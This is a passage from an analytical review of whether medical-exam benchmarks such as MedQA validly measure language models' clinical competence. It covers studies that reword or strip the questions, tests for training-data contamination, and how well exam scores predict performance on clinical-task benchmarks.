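This is common outside medicine too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53 per cent of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About 38 per cent took material from human examinations or other existing sources. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

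Bean and colleagues use a mathematics exam to show what can go wrong when a test written for people is given to models. The AIME, an American school competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it handles large, awkward numbers. Question writers similarly kept medical vignettes short and complete so that a candidate could finish hundreds in a day, and a model that has mastered them may never have had to cope with a long, disorganised record.

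Part of the problem is that developers rarely define medical competence. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, say that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a test without explicitly defining the idea. To define competence, developers would have to decide, for example, whether it includes noticing that a patient has left something out. If it does, a test in which patients never leave anything out can't fully measure competence.

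Sühr and colleagues worry that such scores work as false certificates. They mention the publicity when GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, and three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge punished for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The danger is plausible, but they give no evidence that these lawyers trusted the system because of its exam score.

Defenders of the scores can answer that critics ask more of models than anyone asks of doctors. State boards relied on the USMLE for years before Norcini's team linked its scores to patient mortality, and new graduates don't have to prove that their patients will live longer.

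This answer is partly right. Anyone who calls the examination meaningless when a model passes should not count it against a model that fails. Critics can also overrate the other evidence about doctors. Supervisors' ratings of the new hospitalists, for instance, did not predict patients' deaths. If a supervisor's approval is such a poor guide to a doctor's results, it would be unfair to reject a model for lacking it.

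But the comparison leaves out the other requirements a doctor has to meet. No American state would license a graduate who had passed the written exams but never spoken to a patient, however high her score. Critics who refuse to approve a model on its score alone are applying the same rule. Researchers can also gather more evidence about a model, and more easily, than they can about a student. They can give it the same case a thousand times with a different detail changed each time, which would be impractical with a student, and it keeps no memory of earlier attempts unless they allow it to.

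### What different claims would need

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. The most modest is that a model has medical knowledge, in the sense that it answers a wide range of medical questions correctly. Licensing-style questions are well suited to testing this if the answer key is reliable and the model hasn't memorised the questions. The tester should also check that rewording the questions doesn't change the model's answers, and that those answers don't depend on the list of options. The model doesn't need to resemble a person for any of this, so measurement invariance matters only if someone also claims that the model knows as much as a doctor with the same score.

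A stronger claim is that the model can reason over a complete written case. A high score is some evidence for this, because many of the questions are hard to answer without combining several findings. But a model, like a student, may reach the right option by a shortcut, so the tester also has to show that the answer depends on the findings that matter. The model should become less confident that the young man with weak limbs has Guillain-Barré syndrome if his reflexes were still brisk, but not if only his name or the order of the options changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka would also ask for a theory of what reasoning consists of in a model and how it should show up in the answers. Nobody has a settled theory of this kind even for doctors, so for now the claim has to rest on how the model behaves when the case changes.

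No score on written cases can establish the strongest claim, that the model is competent to practise, because such cases leave out gathering the findings and the care that follows. The claim also means little unless it specifies the job. A model that talks to patients at home has to ask the right questions and recognise an emergency from a vague description. One that drafts discharge letters has to include everything important. The hospital also needs to know how many drafts contain a serious mistake and how often the doctor catches those mistakes before signing.

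## Experiments that change the questions

Researchers have changed questions and asked them again to test whether models' answers depend on the patient described. Some changes, such as moving the right answer from option A to option D, shouldn't affect the score of a model that has solved the case. Deleting the whole vignette leaves no patient to reason about, so the score should drop to roughly chance.

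It is easy to read too much into these results, because a changed question may also be harder for a doctor, and few of the experiments tested any people. Many of the models are also old by now.

### Moving and relabelling the options

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025. They took samples of 100 questions that every model in a group had answered correctly, shuffled the options and asked again. The five large models, including OpenAI's o1, mostly gave the same answers. The three small ones changed their answers much more often. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had memorised answers and were not applying what they knew.

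Lucky guesses would produce a similar drop, though. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 60. It gets about 15 of those right, for a total of 55. If researchers keep only those 55 questions and shuffle the options, the model will get the 40 right again but only about four of the 15. It scores 44 out of 55, losing a fifth of its marks without having memorised anything. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that several models all got right, but that can't remove it entirely.

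The small models did better when Wen and colleagues proposed an answer and asked whether it was true or false. The team takes this as a sign that the models already had the knowledge. But a blind guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question and only a quarter of the time with four options, so some improvement is unsurprising.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions from MedQA and two similar sets, using seven versions of each question. One version only moved the right answer to position D, another only removed the option letters, and a third only replaced the letters with Roman numerals. With these three changes, the scores of the three strongest models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025) fell by less than six percentage points in every case but one, in which GPT-5-mini's score fell by about ten.

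A poorly written instruction can lower a model's score more than shuffling the answer options does. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, noticed that models in an earlier test tended to choose the letter used in a sample answer, which was there only to show the format. The team removed the sample and, where it could, restricted replies to valid answers. The score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8 to 55.8 per cent, though some of that gain may come from better-formatted replies. The score of the best model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, hardly changed (75.8 per cent before, 75.1 after).

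### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

In the best-known of these experiments, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct answer in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" (*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). A clinician checked each question, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. They argued that a model that had solved the case should choose this option, since its answer was no longer listed.

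They ran the test in March and April 2025 on six models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), fell from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57, or 8.8 percentage points. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, lost 16.2 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling from 55 correct answers to 29, or 38.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by amounts in between, but the article's text and table don't match on how much each one lost. The article's confidence intervals also seem to come from a different set of questions, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74 rather than 1/68.

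Bedi and colleagues say that the swap leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, which is true for some questions. But many licensing questions ask for the best of several defensible options, and removing the best one changes the problem. If "none of the other answers" replaced prednisone in Hift's question about the young woman with nosebleeds, antiretroviral therapy, which she does need, would still be on the list, and a good candidate might choose it as the most urgent treatment left. The clinician's check should have removed questions like this, but it relied on one person's judgement.

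A more serious weakness is that "none" was the right answer to all 68 questions, so a program that always chose it would score 100 per cent without reading them. Lasik and colleagues saw something similar with MediPhi, a small medical model. It was the only one of their 21 models that scored higher on altered questions, and only in Polish, where it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct". A fairer test would include questions where "none" is an option but wrong.

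Other models seem to avoid the option. Cocchieri and colleagues also showed three models the options with the question hidden. When "None of the provided options" was one of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it for about 1 per cent of MedQA questions and GPT-5-mini for 3.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The models had no patient information to reason about, so they must have had a general bias against "none". The same bias probably explains part of the drop in accuracy when the question was visible. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.6 per cent on the standard questions to 64.1 per cent on the "none" version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9 to 55.2.

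People may well find questions harder too when "none of the above" replaces the right answer, because students learn to expect the right answer on the list. None of these teams gave such questions to doctors. Wen and colleagues admit that people would probably become inconsistent if "none of the above" appeared alongside the right answer, but they expect people to cope when it replaces the right answer.

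The weakness would still matter in a hospital, where a program that has to match patients to a fixed list of diagnoses will sometimes be given a patient who has none of them. Wen and colleagues left "none" off the list and instructed the models to say if no option was correct. Most models did so for fewer than 40 per cent of the questions, though they had answered all of them correctly in their original form.

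### Taking the options away

In *It is Too Many Options*, Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) paired multiple-choice questions with free-response versions and gave both to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024 or earlier. Without options, the models' scores fell by an average of 39.43 percentage points. The people they tested fell by 22.29 points, close to the 21 points that students at 20 British medical schools lost. The human fall is more than half the size of the models', so only the remaining 17 points or so need an explanation specific to models.

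Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test in September 2026 on newer models. Across 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other sets, the average score of 12 models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna lost least (23.9 points), and the two models trained specially for medicine, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost most (40.0 and 37.6). These are some of the results for MedQA alone:

| Model | Released | With options | Without options |
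|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 94.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | June 2026 | 94.7% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 94.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | March 2026 | 91.9% | 55.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 92.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 67.5% | 35.1% |

Qwen 3.5 9B scores less than three points below Qwen 3.7 Plus when the questions include answer options, but 15 points below it when they don't. A hospital looking for a small model to run on its own computers could easily be misled if it compared only the scores with options.

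The table also allows a rough comparison with the students' positive cue rate, the share of questions missed without options that they got right with them. GPT-5.6 Luna missed 23.5 per cent of the MedQA questions without options and 5.3 per cent with them. If it kept all the marks it had already earned, its positive cue rate was:

(23.5 − 5.3) / 23.5 ≈ 0.77

The British students' rate was 0.43, with five options instead of four. The model may be much better than students at using a list, or many of its "wrong" free answers may have been reasonable answers that didn't match the key.

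The second explanation may be right, because nearly a third of NBME's own items were too ambiguous to mark fairly without their options, and Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't filter out such items. One question in their sample, from an Indian entrance examination, asks only for "the true statement" about a milk tooth, which nobody could answer without seeing the options.

Cocchieri and colleagues, who handled this more carefully, found a much smaller effect. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the last sentence of each question so that it made sense without the options, and they dropped questions that it couldn't convert. GPT-5-mini scored 85.8 per cent without options and 90.6 with them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.6 and 88.9. Some small models did better without options. Llama3-Med42-8B, for example, scored 72.0 per cent without them and 65.4 with them.

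Dropping bad questions can't explain much of the difference between the two studies, at least on MedQA, where Cocchieri and colleagues removed only 14 of 1,273. The marking probably matters more. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model compare each answer with the key, while Cocchieri's team had a model match each answer to the original option it fitted best. Suppose the key is "renal ultrasound", the distractors are three blood tests, and the model answers "a scan of the kidneys". A marker that sees all the options will accept this, while one that sees only the key may reject it for not specifying the type of scan. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on how the marker treats an answer that is roughly right.

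### Hiding the question

The opposite experiment keeps the options and hides everything else. Random guessing among four options gives an average score of 25 per cent. Cocchieri and colleagues found that their three strongest models scored between 39 and 44 per cent on MedQA from the options alone. Two of them scored above 50 per cent, but only on the medical parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test with mostly short questions. In an older experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 37.34 per cent with the question completely hidden, and the three models in that experiment averaged 6.7 percentage points above chance.

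The options evidently contain information about the answer. Sometimes this is a flaw in the writing, like the "real" in "derealization", but ordinary medical knowledge can also make the options informative. In the MedQA item about the young man with pain on urinating, someone who saw only the options could sensibly pick chlamydia because it is the most common of the four diseases listed. A doctor forced to guess might do the same, so a score above chance doesn't have to come from exploiting badly written options. Cocchieri and colleagues don't report a human score that would show how well doctors guess.

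A score from the options alone also doesn't show what a model does when it can read the question. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-5-mini scored about 46 per cent from the options alone and 90.6 per cent with the question, so it must have relied heavily on the question. It may have ignored the clues in the options whenever it could solve the case directly.

Cocchieri and colleagues argue that these guesses are fragile because GPT-5-mini got every version right for only 1.9 per cent of the MedQA questions. That low figure mostly reflects how rarely the model chose "none". It scored 3.5 per cent on the "none" version, so it could not have got every version right for more than 3.5 per cent of the questions.

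### An organ that does not exist

Even with the question hidden, the options contain real medical terms that a model may have read about. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing models on an invented organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote multiple-choice questions from it, 488 in all. The researchers translated the questions into French and gave both versions to models from 2023 and 2024, without showing them the textbooks.

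The models averaged 63.8 per cent. Two physicians, who hadn't seen the textbooks either, each answered 100 of the English questions and scored 27 per cent, about what guessing would give.

No model could have learned facts about the Glianorex, so any marks above 25 per cent must have come from something else, perhaps clues in the wording or general medical knowledge applied by analogy. If a question mentions an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex, for example, a drug that suppresses the immune system is a reasonable guess. The result shows that a model can score well on questions in this style without knowing the facts they are supposed to test. Models may still answer real medical questions differently, because they have learned facts that they can use.

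Griot and colleagues ran further tests on DeepSeek-V3, a model from March 2025, to find out where its marks came from. It scored 70.1 per cent on the full questions and 46.5 per cent on the options alone. With only the options, it was therefore 21.5 points above chance, nearly half of its 45.1-point advantage on the full questions. Asking it to think step by step made almost no difference (70.3 per cent). The researchers found no significant sign that it favoured longer answers.

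Some of its written explanations openly relied on test-taking technique. One included the claim that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". In another, it chose an option partly because it looked the most "constructed". At other times it made up facts about the organ, such as the best way to scan it, or took them from real autoimmune diseases.

The strongest objection is that language models wrote the questions. A model may write true and false options in slightly different styles, and another model trained on similar text may detect the difference. The two physicians rated the questions 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7 for quality, but they could still have missed such clues. Human examiners might leave fewer clues, or different ones. The physicians also said they resorted to guessing, so they may not have looked for clues as hard as an exam candidate would. Even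 so, the gap between 27 and 64 per cent is far too large to be chance.

### The rebuilt Polish examinations

Lasik and colleagues changed questions on a much larger scale. They collected 38,431 questions from Polish examinations for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, including official English versions of some, and found that they could alter 68 per cent of them. They made four kinds of change:

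- Where the options were combinations of numbered statements, such as "1, 3 and 4", the model had to list all the true statements itself.
- Where an option said something like "C and D are correct", the team removed it, and the model had to mark every correct answer.
- In some questions, "none of the answers is correct" replaced the key.
- In others, the options disappeared and the model had to write an answer.

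Qwen3.5-122B scored highest of the 21 models on the first three kinds, at only 47.0 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent on the same questions in their original form. Its score fell by about 28.5 points in English and 31 in Polish. Most other models lost more in at least one language, and some lost over 40 points.

Much of this fall could happen without any change in what the model knows. Suppose a model judges any single statement correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all five statements in a question right with a probability of:

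0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A model could do better on the original question, because knowing that one statement is false may rule out three of the five combinations. A blind guess is also more likely to be right on the original, where picking one of five options succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Guessing which of five statements are true succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Students would face the same problem, but Lasik and colleagues didn't give them the altered questions. The new scores may well be a better guide to a model's knowledge, since a doctor needs to know which statements are true and not just which combination looks best. But the altered questions are also harder to answer by elimination or luck, so the difference between the old and new scores doesn't measure how much reasoning a model lacks.

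On the open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1 per cent across the examinations. Another language model marked the answers. In a sample of 743 answers from four other models, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted only 220. The study left out the leading commercial models, so its best score understates what models could do in 2026.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

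A model may also do well because the test questions were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Developers rarely publish this data, so outsiders have to look for signs in the model's output that it memorized the questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed 12 models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best two rebuilt about a quarter of the questions well enough that another language model judged the rebuilt and original versions to test the same thing. This looks like memory, and the models were also more accurate on the questions they could rebuild (88.4 per cent correct, compared with 81.0 for the others).

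But the researchers' own checks suggest that the models inferred the questions. They had a language model inspect 120 of the accepted reconstructions, and it judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and textbook knowledge. It found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, but this is weaker evidence because the instructions had told models not to invent patient details. The gap in accuracy also disappeared when the researchers compared different models on the same question, because some questions are easier both to rebuild and to answer.

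In a more direct test, researchers gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to write the rest. In one condition the prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact wording, and in the other it said only that the text was a medical examination question. A model that had memorised the text should do better when the prompt names the dataset. The completions resembled the originals almost equally in both conditions (22.4 and 22.3 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match). Only ten out of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word when the dataset was named, and four when it was not.

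Lasik and colleagues compared examinations from different years, using a quiz that checks whether a model can pick out the original wording of a question from altered copies. If examination questions had leaked into the training data, models should recognise those from 2015 and 2020 more often than those from 2026, but they did not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated contamination was about 18 per cent for 2015, 19 per cent for 2020 and between 13.5 and 18 per cent for 2026. Meta released that model in December 2024, so it can't have trained on an examination held in 2026. Unless the examiners reused old questions, most of the contamination the quiz detected must be false alarms.

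These tests check whether a model has memorized a question's wording. A model could learn that a certain set of findings goes with a certain answer without retaining the wording, perhaps from a discussion of the question on a student forum. That would raise its score without any of these tests detecting it, although students learn from practice questions in roughly the same way. Models can also score high without contamination, as the Glianorex questions show.

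*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate so that models aren't repeatedly tested on the same questions. If language models write the new questions, however, they may include the same kinds of clue that helped models answer questions about the Glianorex.

### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Sensitivity to the order and labels of the options has shrunk most clearly. It now occurs mainly in small models, though Warner's team found that it could still affect Grok 4.

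Removing the answer options probably lowers scores less than it used to, at least for the strongest models. The models Singh tested, from 2024 or earlier, lost 39 points on average, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 24 in 2026, about as much as people do. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and marking. Release date alone doesn't explain the improvement, since Qwen 3.5 9B came out in 2026 and lost 37 points.

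Models have had trouble with "none of the other answers" for longer. The two reasoning models Bedi tested handled the change better than the rest, which suggested that reasoning might solve the problem. But GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, lost 26 points in a similar test by Cocchieri and colleagues. They had set it to reason only briefly to save money, so it might have done better with longer reasoning. None of the teams that tried this change tested the leading commercial models of 2026.

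Newer models seem no worse at guessing the answer from the options. GPT-5-mini did somewhat better at this than GPT-4o, though again on different questions. A model that knows more medicine can better guess what question a list of four diseases was written for, so this ability may keep growing as models improve.

### What a fall shows

If a score falls when the format changes, the original score depended partly on the format. This refutes the claim that a model scoring 95 per cent on MedQA would get 95 per cent of such cases right however a doctor presented them. It doesn't show that the model wasn't reasoning. Students still reason when the options are removed, but they also lose marks, because the options helped them and some questions are unclear without them.

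A steady score after the answer options are shuffled is also limited evidence, because it doesn't rule out memorisation. A model that had memorised the words of the right answer would find them wherever they appeared in the list.

Most of these experiments changed the answer options but not the patient's case. We would learn more about clinical reasoning from changes to the case itself. Griot and colleagues cite work by Gallifant's team, who swapped brand and generic names of drugs and saw scores drop by up to 10 per cent, although the drugs were the same. A researcher could also change a finding that matters to the diagnosis, such as the weak young man's lost reflexes, and give the new question to both doctors and models. If only the doctors changed their diagnosis, that would be much better evidence that the models had failed to reason than a lower score on a harder format.

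## Exam scores against performance on clinical tasks

A hospital choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with the higher exam score will also do better at the hospital's work, such as finding a drug dose in a patient's notes or suggesting a diagnosis for someone who has just arrived in the emergency department. Researchers can study this cheaply by giving models written cases and old records, without patients or clinicians taking part.

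### How closely exam scores track other results

Kim and Yoon made the broadest comparison in *Questioning Our Questions* (2025). They collected 168 studies that had each tested at least three language models on a medical task, with 702 results for 85 models in total, and looked up the same models' scores on MedQA and 14 other benchmarks. For each task and benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on the task and their ranking on the benchmark. MedQA's average correlation was 0.59, the highest of the 15 benchmarks.

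The typical task involved only three or four models. With three models and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If the exam order is A, B, C and the task order is A, C, B, it is 0.5. An average of 0.59 is therefore slightly better than getting one neighbouring pair the wrong way round every time. Kim and Yoon also report a second measure, Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings. It averaged 0.52 for MedQA, which converts to a proportion of pairs as follows:

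(1 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.76

So if a hospital compared two models from one of these studies and picked the one with the higher MedQA score, it would choose the better model for the task about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

Much of the link between exam scores and performance on clinical tasks may have little to do with medicine. Scores on school arithmetic problems (0.54) and programming exercises (0.52) predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA scores did. This fits Kearns's finding that benchmark scores generally seem to reflect mainly a model's size.

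The agreement also varied with the kind of task:

| Task | Number of tasks | Agreement with MedQA ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 |

MedQA scores best predicted performance on the tasks most similar to the exam. They were least predictive for information extraction, which includes finding facts in clinical notes. Luo's ranking of models by exam ability also did not predict how well they summarised notes.

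Kim and Yoon call all of these results "clinical performance", but 66 per cent of them came from multiple-choice questions, and many of the tasks used board examinations or quizzes. The agreement was 0.76 for tasks taken from board examinations and 0.54 for those based on clinical vignettes. The overall figure of 0.59 therefore probably overstates how well MedQA predicts performance on tasks closer to clinical work. But it could also be too low, because some of the studies used only a few dozen questions, so luck affected their rankings, and Kim and Yoon had to estimate about 42 per cent of the medical benchmark scores, which were unpublished.

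### Why the link may not help with the leading models

Kim and Yoon's studies stop in January 2025 and leave out reasoning models. They often compared models of very different strength, such as GPT-4 with a small open model. A hospital choosing a model today would more likely compare ones that all score about 95 per cent on MedQA. That comparison has the same problem of restricted range as the studies of doctors' exam scores and patient deaths.

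A standard formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If *r* is the correlation among all models, and the leaders' exam scores are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation among the leaders is:

r_leaders = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose the leaders' scores are a fifth as spread out as those of the models in these studies. Then:

0.59 × 0.2 / √(1 − 0.348 + 0.348 × 0.04) ≈ 0.14

If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the model with the higher exam score would then be better at the clinical tasks about 55 times in 100. The formula is only approximate for rankings, and it assumes that the same trend holds among the top-scoring models. Even so, exam scores might be of little help in choosing among strong models.

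### Matching exam questions to hospital records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that nobody should rely on a medical benchmark until someone has checked it against real clinical work. They reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60 per cent tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Researchers who run such tests often claim that a model "encodes clinical knowledge" or reasons like a doctor. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that licensing questions serve the same purpose for a model as for people.

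Alaa and colleagues compare medical benchmarks with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how depressed someone is. Psychologists have compared its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses and checked whether its questions cover the recognised symptoms. One researcher found that it fully covered six of the nine official criteria of the time, partly covered two and missed agitation. Alaa and colleagues want the same checks for medical benchmarks. They note that this is unusually feasible in medicine because hospitals already keep records of millions of real decisions.

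They tried this with MedQA and the records of a large academic medical centre. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes by doctors that named that answer in the assessment and plan section. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the matched records. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is calculated from those three.

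| Model | MedQA | Matched records | Records, if right on the MedQA question | Records, if wrong on the MedQA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

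Every model did worse on the records than on the questions. Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a correct MedQA answer hardly improves the odds that a model will get similar real cases right, because the third column of figures is not much higher than the second. But the second column already includes the questions that the model got right. A fairer comparison is with the questions it got wrong. For JSL MedLlama, that figure is:

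(0.37 − 0.61 × 0.49) / 0.39 ≈ 0.18

This model was right on 49 per cent of the records that matched its correct answers and on only 18 per cent of those that matched its mistakes. Three other models show gaps of a similar size. These calculations are approximate because the published figures are rounded, and common diseases may simply be easier in both settings. For most of these models, though clearly not for GPT-4, a single exam answer was still a good deal of help in predicting performance on similar records.

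MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 came sixth out of seven on the exam questions and first on the records, and the correlation between the two rankings is about zero. Alaa and colleagues take this as evidence that MedQA may not measure medical knowledge. (They write that GPT-4 came top on MedQA, although their own table puts PMY MedLlama above it.) GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, so its score there may understate its medical knowledge. Excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.1, but six models are far too few for a firm conclusion.

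The matching was also crude, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. A question like Hift's about the young woman with nosebleeds, whose answer is prednisone, could be paired with notes about a man who takes prednisone for asthma, which pose a different problem. The records also came without answer options, which may have made the task harder, since all the models did worse on MedQA when the researchers added more options.

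In a second experiment, Alaa and colleagues compared the content of MedQA questions with that of real notes. The notes contained many more medical concepts than the MedQA vignettes, and MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

Alaa and colleagues argue that hospitals should validate exam questions even though they could test models on their own records, because tests built from records also involve choices that need checking, and privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to share data. A hospital could instead run a public benchmark privately and publish only how well the benchmark predicted performance on its records. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that had predicted performance well in the most hospitals. This seems practical, although each hospital would have to repeat the work as new models appeared.

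### Exam ability and written answers

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a much stronger link, but their task was much closer to the exam. They used 2,815 secret multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national test for medical undergraduates. More than 40,000 students had answered questions from this bank, so the researchers knew how hard each question was for people.

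In an adaptive test, a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. A model that answers a question correctly usually gets a harder one next, and the test stops once the estimate of its ability is precise enough. The 38 models answered an average of 37 questions each, and the resulting ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set of questions.

To check that these scores didn't just reflect skill at multiple choice, Zheng and colleagues gave 34 of the models a set of 141 medical knowledge questions without answer options. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and the medical model Baichuan-M3, marked the responses against reference answers written by medical experts. The 34 models' ability on the exam questions correlated at 0.83 with each judge's marks.

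This correlation is good evidence that multiple-choice scores are not mostly the product of test-taking tricks. If they were, removing the options should have changed the models' ranking considerably. But both formats test knowledge, and neither tests whether a model can manage a patient over time or find something in a long record. The models' exam scores also ranged from 32 to 91 per cent, and a range that wide makes a high correlation easier to get.

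The test is less informative about the strongest models, because the hardest question in the bank had a difficulty of only 1.44, well below their abilities. The top three had estimated abilities of 2.25, 2.24 and 2.17 on the full set of questions, and these differences are much smaller than the standard error of about 0.3 at which the adaptive test stopped. Zheng and colleagues report that the adaptive test still ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full set. This agreement is surprisingly close given the test's error, since many neighbouring models differed by less than 0.05.

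### Why 92 and 44.8 are hard to compare

Two scores reported in 2026 made the gap between exams and clinical work look very large. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reported that the best language model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8 per cent on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from clinical text. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) took the BRIDGE score to mean that the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

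*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't support either statement as worded. The 92 belongs to DeepSeek-R1, which scored 44.2 on BRIDGE, while the 44.8 belongs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a trivial difference. More importantly, 44.8 is an average of scores measured differently for each kind of task, not a percentage of tasks. BRIDGE has 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations.

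An average across clinical tasks can hide large differences between them. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of all 95 models both at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another (87.6) and at assigning standard medical codes to notes (9.9). The average of the two scores is 48.8, which describes neither ability. The 9.9 should worry a hospital that wants help with billing codes, but it matters little to one that wants to sort notes into categories.

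Some of the shortfall also arose because the models had not been shown what form of answer the researchers wanted. When Wu and colleagues included five worked examples with each task, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 44.2 to 51.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples are too few to teach a model much medicine, but they can show it whether "severe chest pain" counts as one finding or two. Multiple-choice questions don't need such examples because the answer is always a letter.

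Differences in marking also make the comparison harder. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, but two good summaries of the same note can share few words. Alaa and colleagues cite research showing that ROUGE, a common automatic measure of overlap with a reference text, misses much of what makes a clinical summary good. A low score from such a measure on a writing task may partly reflect different wording.

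The main limitation is that no doctors took the test. Wu and colleagues took the correct answers from the original datasets without having clinicians recheck them, and they list a validated human baseline as future work. A score of 44.8 on BRIDGE would be alarming if experienced doctors scored 95, but much less so if they scored 55. The paper is good evidence that exam-style questions leave out tasks on which the models of 2024 and 2025 were weak, especially medical coding. It can't show that models are half as competent at clinical work as they are at exams.

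### Cases in which every answer must be right

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) turned 1,407 case reports from the first half of 2025 into sequences of questions that follow a patient from the first visit to long-term care. In one case, a 30-year-old woman has had a painful knee for two years. The model interprets an X-ray, chooses the next test, reads the biopsy, picks a chemotherapy regimen and eventually decides what to do when the cancer has spread and two regimens have failed. The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's o3, got 35.7 per cent of cases right.

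These are still multiple-choice questions, with ten options each. The score is low largely because a case counts as right only if the model answers every question in it correctly, and the average case has 4.69 questions. If a model had the same chance of getting each question right, and its mistakes were independent, that chance would be:

0.357^(1/4.69) ≈ 0.80

By the same rule, a model that answered 95 per cent of questions correctly would get about 79 per cent of cases fully right. Mistakes probably cluster in the hardest cases, so o3's share of correct answers may be somewhat below 80 per cent, but it is certainly far above 36 per cent.

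The strict rule is reasonable, because a doctor who diagnoses the tumour correctly and then chooses the wrong drug has not treated the patient well. But a score under this rule can't be compared with a MedQA score, which counts each question separately. LiveClin is also harder because about 42 per cent of its questions require the model to interpret an image or a table, and because it uses published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients.

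Unlike BRIDGE, LiveClin has a human baseline. Seventy-eight doctors answered 100 of the cases, each within their own specialty. Senior doctors ("chief physicians" in the Chinese system) did best. GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly higher than attending physicians, the grade below, and the other models scored lower. A score of 35.7 per cent was therefore about as good as an ordinary specialist's. o3's score may be slightly inflated because o3 also wrote the questions and made the first checks on them before doctors reviewed them, but GPT-5 scored only 0.2 points lower.

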